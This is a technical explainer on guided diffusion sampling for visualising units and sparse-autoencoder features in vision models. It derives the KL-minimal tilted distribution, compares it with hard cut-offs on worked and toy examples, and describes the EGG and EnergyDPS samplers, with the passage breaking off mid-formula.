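# Explaining the Internal Features of Vision Models with Guided Diffusion Sampling

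## What it means to explain a unit with a generated image

Guided diffusion sampling is a method for finding out what an internal part of an image-recognition network responds to. A researcher picks one internal quantity of the network and steers a separate model, which generates realistic pictures, towards pictures that make that quantity large. Someone then looks at the results and tries to work out what they have in common. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, and is the newest approach to a problem researchers have worked on since at least 2009.

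The idea of explaining a unit with an image came from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) applies the idea to artificial networks, where the experiment is much easier because the experimenter can record every unit at once and compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the response.

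### Neurons, channels and SAE features

A vision model passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. A neuron is a single position in a layer, and its activation is the number at that position. Convolutional networks apply the same small detector across the whole image, and the grid of results from one detector is a channel. A unit is a neuron, a channel, or anything else inside the network that yields one number per image. For a grid, that number can be the average or the largest entry. The unit's score, s(x), is its number for an image x.

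Many neurons respond to more than one thing. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If concepts lie along those directions, each neuron contributes to several concepts, and a picture of what excites it will show a mixture of them.

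A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. In the version that Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out, it takes the layer's activation vector a at one position in the image and computes

h = a·W_E + b_E,  z = Top-k(h),  â = z·W_D + b_D.

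The vector h is usually much longer than a. The Top-k step keeps the k largest entries of h and sets the rest to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b until the reconstruction â is close to the original a. The SAE therefore has to rebuild each activation from a few SAE features out of a large set. A feature's activation is its entry in z, and its direction in the layer's space is its row in W_D. Zhou and colleagues use a variant they call a transcoder, whose encoder is a convolution, so a feature's activation at one spot also depends on the neighbouring spots. They describe SAE features as monosemantic, meaning that each represents one concept. Training is intended to produce such features, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

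### Maximising the activation

The obvious way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those with the highest s(x). Nguyen and colleagues describe three problems with this method. The collection may not contain the most informative images. The nine highest-scoring photographs may show only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. And a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

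Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, dropped the restriction to existing images and treated the question as an optimisation problem, which they named activation maximisation:

x* = argmax s(x), over images x of a fixed overall size (norm).

They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of s(x) with respect to each pixel, moved the image a small step in that direction, rescaled it, and repeated until the activation stopped rising. The method uses gradients as ordinary network training does, but it adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. Their networks were small, and their images were 28 × 28 handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They were surprised that nine random starts mostly ended in roughly the same pattern, since the activation isn't guaranteed to have only one peak.

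The plain method fails on larger networks. Nguyen and colleagues show this with the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier for ordinary photographs. Gradient ascent from random pixels produces an image that strongly excites the unit and that the network classifies as a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static to a person.

The optimiser is working correctly, but it can produce any image, and almost none of the possible images are photographs. A CaffeNet input has about 155,000 pixel values, and training shaped the network's responses only to photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. On other inputs, thousands of changes too small to notice can each raise the activation slightly and together raise it a great deal. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) add that the gradient often has large high-frequency components,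 meaning rapid variation from pixel to pixel, whereas natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Olah and colleagues trace some of these high-frequency patterns to layers that skip or pool positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say that nobody fully understands the effect. It is closely related to adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after an almost invisible change.

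### From hand-made penalties to learned priors

Researchers responded by adding a penalty for unnatural images, called a regulariser. The problem becomes x* = argmax [s(x) − R(x)], where the regulariser R(x) is large for unwanted images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied Erhan's approach to image classifiers, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) combined several new regularisers to produce more recognisable pictures. Others penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, or randomly shifted and rotated the image between steps so that only robust patterns survived. These methods improved texture and colour more than shape. The "bell pepper" image now contained several scattered shiny green fragments, and it was hard to tell whether the network had never learned the whole pepper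 or whether pixel-by-pixel optimisation was bad at producing an image of one.

In 2016 Nguyen and different co-authors stopped optimising pixels directly. They trained a generator network G to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into an image, then searched for the code h whose image G(h) excites the unit most. This limited the search to images that G could produce. Image quality rose sharply, but the images for any one unit looked much alike. A successor in 2017 added a learned model of which codes are realistic, and a little random noise at each step for variety. Generators of this kind are still in use. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* uses the firing rates of neurons in living macaques to steer two of them in parallel.

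The 2017 work also recast the task as drawing samples from a distribution instead of searching for a single best image. Nguyen and colleagues describe each update as the sum of a step that raises the chosen unit's activation above the others in its layer, a step towards images that are more probable in general, and some random noise. The second step follows the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is a prior, a probability distribution over images that describes how common each one is before the unit has any influence. Without this step and the noise, the method is essentially Erhan's, which therefore implicitly assumes that all images are equally likely, including static. A penalty R(x) is also a crude prior. The quality of the generated images depends on how good p(x) is.

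### What a diffusion model supplies

Diffusion models are at present a very good source of p(x) for photographs. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, give the standard recipe. Take a clean image x₀ and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

ᾱₜ measures how much of the signal is left at step t, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At ᾱₜ = 0.25, for instance, the noisy image is 0.5 times the original plus 0.87 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise ε from xₜ and t. Generating a picture starts from pure noise. Each step removes a little of the noise that the network predicts and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, until a clean image remains.

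Two by-products of the prediction make guidance possible. The first is the score function, which is unrelated to the unit's score s(x). It is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, so it gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the noisy image more probable. It equals the predicted noise with its sign reversed, up to a known scale factor, because removing noise makes a noisy image more like a typical one. The score function is the middle step of the 2017 update, learned from data at every noise level.

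The other is the denoised estimate. Since the mixing formula is known, one can solve it for the clean image by putting the predicted noise ε̂ in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.

Early in the process, x̂₀ is a blur, roughly an average over all the clean images that xₜ could still become, and it sharpens as the noise decreases. It is useful for interpretability because the vision model under study can process it at any step, whereas the model learned from clean images and may respond erratically to noise. We can therefore measure how strongly the emerging image excites the unit long before the image is finished.

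The two models can be combined using energy, a concept borrowed from physics. An energy is a function that is low where images are wanted and high elsewhere. For a probability distribution it is −log p(x), up to a constant, and for a unit it can be −s(x). Adding two energies is the same as multiplying the corresponding distributions, so adding −β·s(x) to the energy of the prior reweights ordinary images by exp(β·s(x)), where β sets the strength of this reweighting. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used this method in 2023 to guide a diffusion model with a network that predicts the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) applied guided image generation to the inspection of image classifiers.

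A strong pull excites the unit more and takes the samples further from ordinary images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on that distance. For a distribution q of generated images and a prior p,

KL(q‖p) = the average, over images x drawn from q, of log(q(x)/p(x)).

The KL divergence measures how much more often q produces its images than p would. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q produces images that have zero probability under p. Suppose q consists of the 1% of ordinary images that excite the unit most. Each of these images is a hundred times more frequent under q than under p, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For the top 0.01%, it is about 9.2. The divergence compares whole distributions, and doesn't measure whether a particular image is sharp or makes sense to anyone.

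### Activation match and mechanistic faithfulness

An explanatory image can look natural, excite the unit, and accurately show what the unit detects, but it can easily have some of these properties without the others. The static that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper excites its unit but doesn't look like anything. Most holiday photographs look natural but don't excite any given unit. The bird on the branch looks natural and excites its unit, but may still lead the viewer to the wrong conclusion about what the unit detects.

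Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" to mean only the second property, for which "activation match" is a plainer name. Zhou and colleagues, for example, describe an unfaithful explanation in their introduction as one that fails to reflect how the model behaves, but their formal definition is much weaker. It requires only that generated images reach a given level of s(x), either in every image or on average, and they equalise this level when they compare methods. They measure interpretability by closeness to the natural-image prior, while granting that realism and interpretability are different things.

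Mechanistic faithfulness also requires that what the images suggest about a unit agree with what makes it fire on ordinary inputs and with what it does in the rest of the network. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) give an example where a strong activation match does not help. In an SAE trained on representations of fine-grained categories such as bird species, two features can fire on nearly the same images, in the same regions, while one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. To test how much a reader can learn from top-activating images, they showed the language model GPT-5.6-Terra such images for a feature, with the active regions marked, and asked which of two new images would activate the feature more. On bird photographs and features from the image encoder DINOv3, it chose correctly 66.3% of the time, where guessing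 would give 50%. The pairs were deliberately hard, with images that were similar overall but far apart in activation. Still, the example images were real and activated the feature as strongly as any in the training set, so a weak activation match cannot explain the shortfall.

Stronger evidence usually comes from changing the unit and observing the effect. Gu and colleagues turn a feature up or down inside the network and decode the altered representation into an image. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers feed the vision encoder a blank white image, artificially activate a feature, and have a language model describe the image. Neither method relies on a gallery of images that activate the feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that even a coherent gallery may not establish that a feature has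 any causal influence on the model's downstream behavior.

### Four positions on the prior

Olah and colleagues ordered the methods of their day by how strongly each one constrains the image. Unconstrained methods produce adversarial static. Strong constraints produce realistic pictures but reintroduce misleading correlations, such as a branch appearing along with a bird. With a learned prior, it also "may be unclear" which parts of the picture came from the prior and which from the model under study. Researchers today hold four main positions on how strong the constraint should be.

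Zhou and colleagues sample directly from a strong prior, the distribution of natural images supplied by a diffusion model, reweighted by the unit's activation. DiffExplainer and DEXTER also use a diffusion model but steer it through its text prompt, searching for the prompt whose images excite the unit. A third approach keeps the prior weak, because a strong one might hide what the unit responds to. MACO, for example, takes only the strength of each spatial frequency from natural images and optimises the rest. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* goes further and uses no naturalistic constraint at all on images for a model of the human visual cortex, on the grounds that a constrained image might not be true to the model, even though unconstrained images might be hard to recognise. A fourth approach generates no images and instead shows people dataset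 exemplars, the real images that activate the unit most.

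## The case for sampling from a natural-image distribution

Most units respond to many different images. Earlier work had identified neuron 196 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, as a face detector. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), the preprint of the 2017 sampling method, reports that sampling a range of images for this neuron produced human faces, dog faces, and objects that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house. A single best image would have shown at most one of these.

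Zhou and colleagues argue that the explanation of a unit should therefore be a whole distribution of images. Many distributions would activate the unit strongly, and they choose the one that differs least from ordinary images. Write q for the explanation, E_q[s] for the average activation over images drawn from q, and m for the activation level the researcher wants. The problem is then

minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s] ≥ m.

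They call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. The constraint is soft because only the average has to reach m, so individual images can fall short.

The principle is attractive because q differs from p only as much as the activation requires. A hand-made penalty on rough textures alters the picture regardless of what the unit responds to. Under this principle, the only outside influence is p, which is supposed to describe the images the network normally sees.

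### Deriving the tilted distribution

The problem has an exact solution. Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many images, so that q is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The standard tool for minimising something under constraints is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how heavily each constraint weighs against the quantity being minimised. With a multiplier β for the activation and λ for the total, the combined expression is

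L = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) − β(Σ q(x)s(x) − m) + λ(Σ q(x) − 1).

At the minimum, a tiny change in any q(x) leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each q(x) is zero:

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βs(x) + λ = 0.

Solving for q(x) gives p(x) exp(βs(x)) times a factor exp(−1 − λ), which is the same for every image and has to take whatever value makes the total equal 1. Hence

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = E_p[exp(βs)].

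This is the tilted distribution. For continuous images the sums become integrals and the answer stays the same.

Setting the derivative to zero only produces a candidate. An identity in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), which concerns steering image generators towards a reward, completes the argument. If β is such that q_β has mean activation exactly m, then for any other q with finite KL,

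KL(q‖p) − KL(q_β‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β(E_q[s] − m).

Neither term on the right can be negative when q meets the constraint, so no permitted distribution is closer to p than q_β. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves the same result for a search for failures in safety-critical systems. The mathematics is therefore general and not in dispute. Zhou and colleagues make the new claim that this mathematics describes a good explanation of a unit.

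The researcher picks m, which determines β. The mean activation of q_β is the slope of log Z(β). It rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation, which is never negative, so a search that repeatedly halves an interval can find the right β. If ordinary images already average m or more, β is zero and q equals p. Near the solution, raising the mean activation by one unit increases the KL by about β nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural).

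If two images activate the unit equally, exp(βs(x)) is the same for both, so their relative frequency is the same after the tilt as it was under p.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Ninety per cent of ordinary images don't activate the unit, 9% give it an activation of 2, and 1% give it an activation of 5. The mean activation is 0.23, and a researcher wants to raise it to 2.3. One way is to throw out every image with zero activation, and another is to tilt the distribution toward images with higher activations.

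| | Ordinary images | After cutting off s = 0 | After tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with activation 0 | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Share with activation 2 | 9% | 90% | 23% |
| Share with activation 5 | 1% | 10% | 37% |
| Mean activation | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| KL from p, in nats | 0 | 2.30 | 1.22 |

The cut-off makes each surviving image ten times as common, so its KL is log 10, or 2.30. The tilt needs a β of about 0.88, which multiplies the three shares by 1, 5.8 and 82.5. The resulting weights are 0.90, 0.53 and 0.83, and their sum, Z, is 2.25. The tilt's KL is therefore βm − log Z = 2.03 − 0.81 = 1.22.

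The tilt reaches the same mean with little more than half the KL. But about 40% of its samples do not activate the unit at all, because the constraint applies only to the average. The tilt compensates for them by making the rarest and most strongly activating kind of image 37 times as common as it was. In a set of four samples, an average of 1.6 will not activate the unit, and all four will activate it only about 13% of the time.

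The tilt also changes the mix of images that activate the unit. Ordinarily, nine out of ten of them are of the moderate kind. The cut-off preserves that ratio, but the tilt makes the strong kind the majority. Of the two methods, only the cut-off correctly shows what is usually in view when the unit fires.

The share of inactive images shrinks as the target rises, to about 11% at a target mean of 4. In their experiments on DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues aim for activations about as high as the highest in ImageNet, and their sampler switches off the guidance whenever an image's activation exceeds a preset level. Inactive samples may therefore be rare in practice. But that rule applies to each image rather than to the average, so the method used in practice already differs noticeably from the theory's soft constraint.

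### Reading the tilt as a posterior

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior after observing evidence y is proportional to p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is the prior and p(y|x) is the probability of the evidence if x is true. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) treats this update as a special case of tilting, in which log p(y|x) replaces the unit's activation and β is 1.

The tilted distribution q_β is a posterior if the evidence has probability proportional to exp(βs(x)) given image x. For example, suppose an alarm is wired to the unit and goes off with probability exp(β(s(x) − s_max)) when the network is given image x, where s_max is the highest possible activation. The alarm always goes off at the highest activation, and its probability falls exponentially as the activation decreases. For someone who hears the alarm but can't see the image, the posterior distribution over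 images is q_β.

This also explains why inactive images cause 40% of the alarms. In the example, the alarm goes off for about 1.2% of the inactive images, 7% of the moderate ones and all of the strong ones. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, that gives about 109, 64 and 100 alarms, respectively. Inactive images very rarely set off the alarm, but there are so many of them that they cause the largest share, just as most positive results in a test for a rare disease can come from healthy people.

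The posterior reading is useful because researchers already had algorithms for sampling from the posterior of a diffusion model, and Zhou and colleagues adapt one of them. But it doesn't favor the tilt over the cut-off, because the cut-off is also a posterior, whose evidence is simply that the activation exceeded m. The alarm is hypothetical, and β, which sets its sensitivity, depends on the researcher's choice of target.

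### Comparison with a hard cut-off

A hard constraint requires every image to satisfy s(x) > m. Zhou and colleagues show that the closest distribution to p under this constraint is p restricted to those images and rescaled, which is the cut-off in the example. Each distribution is therefore optimal for its own constraint. Zhou and colleagues then give three arguments for the soft constraint.

One argument is that when images are selected by an activation cut-off m, most of them may barely pass it. Let f be the density of the activation over ordinary images and F̄(m) the share of images with activations above m. The boundary mass, which is the proportion of images above the cut-off that lie within a small distance δ of it, is about δ·f(m)/F̄(m). When activations thin out quickly above m, most of the selected images are close to the cut-off, and a viewer may mistake these marginal cases for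 typical ones. Tilting reduces the boundary mass by giving more weight to higher activations.

The inequality is correct, but boundary mass leaves out the images in the tilted distribution whose activation is below the cut-off m, and these activate the unit even less than the images it counts. An image near the cut-off also isn't necessarily a weak example. If m is the fourth-highest activation in a dataset of a million photographs, an image that just passes is still one of the strongest known.

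A cut-off can also have an upper limit. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2019) generates natural-looking images whose activations all lie in a chosen band, then compares bands. For the "volcano" output of CaffeNet, images from both high and low bands showed volcanoes, but those from high bands had much more lava and smoke. The method pushes samples apart to cover the band, so it doesn't show how common each kind of image is. However, it keeps every image's activation within the band, which the tilt does not.

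Zhou and colleagues give a similar example. Samples that weakly activated one feature showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Samples that strongly activated it always contained a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. They conclude that looking only at extreme activations can hide part of what a feature responds to. This is a good reason to look at a range of activation levels, but it doesn't favour the soft constraint in particular, because bands would reveal the same thing.

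They next argue that a cut-off is unstable. If m rises slightly, some images that were allowed get probability zero, so the KL from the old distribution to the new one is infinite. For the tilt, the KL between nearby values of β is close to ½(β − β′)² times the variance of the activation, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as β′ approaches β. However, the infinite KL overstates how much the cut-off distribution changes. If the new cut-off removes 1% of the surviving images, the KL in the opposite direction is only about 0.01.

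Total variation distance is a fairer measure here. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images, and in this case it is also 0.01. Zhou and colleagues use this measure too, and the cut-off still does worse in the case they can solve. When the activation follows a standard normal distribution and the cut-off is at or above its mean, their bounds imply that the cut-off distribution changes at least π times as fast as the tilted one for the same increase in mean activation. The ratio grows without limit as the cut-off rises. Real SAE features don't follow a normal distribution, since the Top-k step sets most of them to zero at any one position, but the result still suggests that strict cut-offs are sensitive.

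The remaining argument is that the tilt always has a lower KL than the cut-off distribution at the same mean activation, as in the example. If the cut-off distribution has mean activation m′, it is one of the candidates in the soft problem with target m′, and the solution to that problem is at least as close to p as any candidate. The result is therefore true by construction. But the soft problem also allows distributions that the hard problem rules out, and the tilt is one of them, so a researcher who needs every image to activate the unit cannot use it.

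### Why one best image can mislead

The case against showing a single optimised image is stronger. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising s(x) − λR(x), where λ is the weight on the penalty R, finds the mode, or highest point, of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). Regularised activation maximisation can therefore be seen as tilting a crude prior and then keeping only the image with the highest density. In high dimensions, that image can be nothing like samples from the same distribution.

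The image with the highest probability density can look nothing like a typical sample, as television static shows. Suppose each of d pixel values is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with zero standing for mid-grey. The density of each pixel is highest at zero, so the image with the highest density is uniform grey. But the squared distance of a sample from grey is the sum of d squared pixel values, each with mean 1, so when d is large the distance is almost always close to √d. The samples therefore lie in a thin shell around the grey image. Practically no samples land near the centre, despite its high density, because it takes up so little of the space.

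Zhou and colleagues prove that, for images with d pixel values, the probability of a sample landing within half the typical distance of the centre is at most exp(−9d/64). With 100 pixel values, this is less than one in a million. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, which makes the bound about 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. Adding a little random variation to the optimised image doesn't help, because the variation would have to be on the scale of √d to reach the shell where typical samples lie, and optimising with that much variation amounts to sampling.

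Diffusion models trained on natural images show the same effect. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers towards images with unusually high density under the model. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the starting noise level, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its density. On a dataset of faces, the density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. The sampler only approximates the mode, because its formula is exact only for normally distributed data, but it almost always found images of higher density than ordinary sampling does.

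This suggests that activation maximisation would tend to drift towards blurry or simplified images even if it used an excellent prior instead of a hand-made penalty, because those images have the highest density. It also means that the density of an individual image is a poor measure of how natural it looks. Minimising KL avoids this problem because it also favours variety. KL equals the average of −log p(x) over the samples minus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. A distribution of only blurry images has a low average −log p(x), but its low entropy raises the KL.

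The argument is about what a typical sample looks like, so an optimised image may still be useful to someone who wants to know how high a unit's activation can go or which pattern activates it most strongly.

### The Gaussian-mixture experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested the theory on a toy problem in which points in a plane replace images. The prior p is a mixture of four equal normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.8, centred at (±2, ±2). The activation depends only on a point's direction from the origin. It is 0 along the diagonal towards the upper right and rises to 8 in the opposite direction, and by symmetry its average under p is 4. For target means of 5, 6 and 7, they adjusted the cut-off and β until each distribution's mean activation matched the target, then compared the two distributions.

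| Target mean | Constraint | Boundary mass | Total variation distance from p | Change when the target rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cut-off | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilt | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Cut-off | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilt | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Cut-off | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilt | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

Boundary mass is the share of points above the cut-off that lie within 0.05 of it. The last column is also a total variation distance. The tilt does better in every comparison, though the boundary masses are nearly equal at a target of 5. At a target of 7, the tilt has less than half the boundary mass and changes about half as much.

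These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that the difference matters to a viewer. Zhou and colleagues write that with hard constraints a tiny change in m can produce "qualitatively different visualizations". In the table, raising the target by 0.08 moves at most 3.5% of the probability. The effect could be larger when a researcher shows only four images and one of them changes, but this experiment has no images, so it can't test that.

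The toy problem is also much less extreme than the real one. For a cut-off, the total variation distance from p equals the share of ordinary cases that it discards, so even the strictest cut-off in the table keeps 38% of them. A real feature can be far more selective. For feature 81 of the DINOv3 transcoder, unguided samples from the diffusion model had a mean activation of about 0.001, and guidance raised it to as much as 16. To reach that level, the tilt must put nearly all its weight on images that are extremely rare under p, where a learned estimate of p is based on the least data. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* warns that a large β risks samples that collapse onto a few types, or that score highly without having the property the score was meant to detect.

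A further experiment with the same four clusters compared three ways of producing samples: drawing a pool of points from p and keeping those with the highest activations, running regularised optimisation from many random starting points, and using a small version of the guided diffusion sampler. Because a finite set of points has no density, Zhou and colleagues blurred every method's samples by the same amount before estimating the KL from p. The guided sampler had the lowest KL at each target mean.

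The result for optimisation is very weak evidence about feature visualisation. The penalty was R(x) = −x₂, where x₂ is the point's vertical coordinate, so the optimiser maximised s(x) + λx₂. This rewards moving upwards, which is an arbitrary preference unrelated to p. The activation never exceeds 8, while the reward for moving upwards has no limit, so nothing in the objective keeps the points near the four clusters. The guided sampler, by contrast, had full information about p, because the toy problem is simple enough to provide the exact gradient of the log-density of the noisy prior. A penalty of −log p(x) would have made the comparison much fairer and tested whether optimisation itself is at fault.

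### Whether closeness to p makes images interpretable

All of these comparisons assume that a low KL from p is desirable in an explanation. Zhou and colleagues go directly from the requirement that samples remain interpretable to humans to the requirement that q stay close to p. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they define "perceptually uninterpretable to humans" as deviating from the natural image distribution. None of the theorems supports this definition. They establish which distribution has the lowest KL, and they would still be true if nobody could make sense of the samples.

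When tilting is used to search for failures, the test results show whether it helps, because each test either makes the system fail or doesn't. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* shows that tilting finds more failures only if the score gives greater exponential weight to failures than to other cases. When tilting is used to explain a unit, the equivalent test would be whether people come to understand the unit better, and KL doesn't measure that.

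Image sets with lower KL sometimes seem harder to interpret. In the three-image example, the tilted set is closer to p, but a viewer has to work out which 40% of the images to ignore. Context can also confuse the viewer, as with the bird on the branch. The tilt preserves the relative frequency of images with equal activation, so birds will appear on branches as often as they do in ordinary photographs, even if branches don't affect the unit's activation. Birds against plain backgrounds would show much more clearly what the unit responds to, but that set would have a higher KL because it removes variation that doesn't affect the activation. Preserving these frequencies can also be an advantage, since the tilt adds no context of its own.

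Zhou and colleagues reply that interpretability requires showing the model's internal behaviour in a form people can understand, which they don't equate with realism. They give two reasons for using natural images. First, people can perceive them directly and inspect what is in them. Second, the network under study is itself a model of natural images, so translating a feature into images should lose very little, whereas translating it into words may discard whatever is hard to describe. They would use a different prior in fields where people can't read the raw data. In full-waveform inversion, for example, they would define the prior over reconstructed velocity models rather than raw waveform measurements.

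The reply reasonably defends natural images as a medium, but it doesn't show that a set of images becomes easier to understand as its KL divergence from p falls. Two sets can consist entirely of natural photographs and still have very different divergences from p, as the cut-off and the tilt do in the three-image example. Zhou and colleagues also argue that natural images are "minimally lossy", but they don't measure this. They do acknowledge that a gap remains between natural images and human concepts, and that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

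An experiment could test the premise directly by showing people sets of images for the same unit, with the same mean activation but different KL, and asking them to predict how the unit responds to new images. The raters in Zhou and colleagues' study compared whole methods, which differ in much more than KL, and judged how clear the shared concept was rather than predicting how the unit would behave.

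## How energy-guided diffusion sampling works

The formula for the tilted distribution doesn't provide a way to draw images from it. The simplest approach is to generate ordinary images with the diffusion model and weight each one by exp(βs(x)), but this wastes most of them. In the three-image example, 100 ordinary images would include about 90 with a weight of 1, nine with a weight of 5.8 and one with a weight of 82.5. Their effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 7, which means they are about as informative as seven images drawn directly from the tilted distribution. If almost no ordinary image activates the unit, the set may contain no useful images.

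Energy-guided sampling avoids this waste by using the unit's activation while the image is still forming.

### One reverse step

Suppose the sampler has reached the noisy image xₜ. It then does five things:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in xₜ.
2. The sampler subtracts that noise and rescales the result to get the denoised estimate x̂₀.
3. The network under study processes x̂₀, which gives the unit's activation s(x̂₀).
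4. Backpropagation computes g, the gradient of s(x̂₀) with respect to the pixels of xₜ.
5. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step and shifts the result in the direction of g.

The fourth step does most of the work. The calculation runs backwards through the vision network to x̂₀, and then through the diffusion model to xₜ. By the chain rule,

g = Jᵀ ∇s(x̂₀),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. For a perfect denoiser, J equals √ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ) times the covariance matrix of the clean images that xₜ could have come from. This matrix describes how those images differ from one another. Multiplying by it keeps the parts of the gradient that match differences between plausible images and shrinks everything else. If none of the plausible images contains pixel-level static, the multiplication removes static from the gradient. This is why the method can follow the same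 unit's gradient as activation maximisation and still produce something that looks like a photograph. A real denoiser is imperfect, so some unnatural patterns can survive.

Backpropagating through two large networks at every step is slow and takes a lot of memory. Zhou and colleagues report 96 seconds and about 14.6 GB per image on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

### Why the unit runs on the denoised estimate

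An older method, classifier guidance, steers a diffusion model towards a class y by adding the gradient of log p(y|xₜ) to the score function. The classifier takes the noisy image xₜ as input, so it has to be trained on noisy images. That is acceptable when the classifier is only a tool for making pictures, but in interpretability the network is the object of study, and retraining it would produce a different network with different units.

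The problem is worse for models of real neurons. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues point out that building one that can handle noisy images would require experimenters to show noisy images to the animals. Running the unit on x̂₀ avoids this, because x̂₀ is an estimate of a clean image. The diffusion model and the neuron model can also use different image formats. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues use a diffusion model that produces 256 × 256 colour images and neuron models that take 100 × 100 greyscale ones, so they shrink each estimate and average its colour channels. Both operations are differentiable, so the gradient passes through them.

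However, the vision network wasn't trained on blurry images like the early estimates either, so its response to one may poorly predict its response to the finished image.

### The EGG and EnergyDPS updates

The papers use conflicting signs for the energy. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues write the energy as the neuron's activation, but their update lowers the energy, so raising the activation requires a minus sign. Zhou and colleagues also call s the energy in their algorithm and add its gradient, but in their appendix they subtract the gradient of an energy. Below, the energy is always −s, and guidance moves the image towards higher s.

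With that convention, the method of Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, energy-guided diffusion (EGG), changes the predicted noise to

ε̃ = ε̂ − λ · g/‖g‖

and then takes an ordinary reverse step with ε̃ in place of ε̂. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives the gradient a length of 1, and the energy scale λ stays fixed throughout the run. They used λ = 10 for one neuron model and 5 for another. The noise in a 256 × 256 colour image has a length of about √196,608, or 443, so λ = 10 changes the predicted noise by only about 2% at each step. The changes add up because they tend to point in similar directions from step to step, while random noise tends to cancel out.

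The fixed length is convenient because units get the same pull even if one's activations are a hundred times larger than another's. But λ then doesn't correspond to any particular β, because the pull stays just as strong when the unit barely responds to changes in the image, where the tilt would make it weak. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues wanted images that excite neurons and didn't claim to sample from an exact distribution.

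EnergyDPS, the sampler of Zhou and colleagues, does aim at the tilt. It adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, developed for reconstructing images from noisy measurements. DPS guides each step with the gradient of the measurement's log-probability, calculated as if x̂₀ were the true image. Zhou and colleagues replace that log-probability with the unit's activation. Writing αₜ for ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁, the update is

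x′ₜ₋₁ = [√αₜ(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₜ)] · xₜ + [√ᾱₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ)/(1 − ᾱₜ)] · x̂₀ + σₜz,

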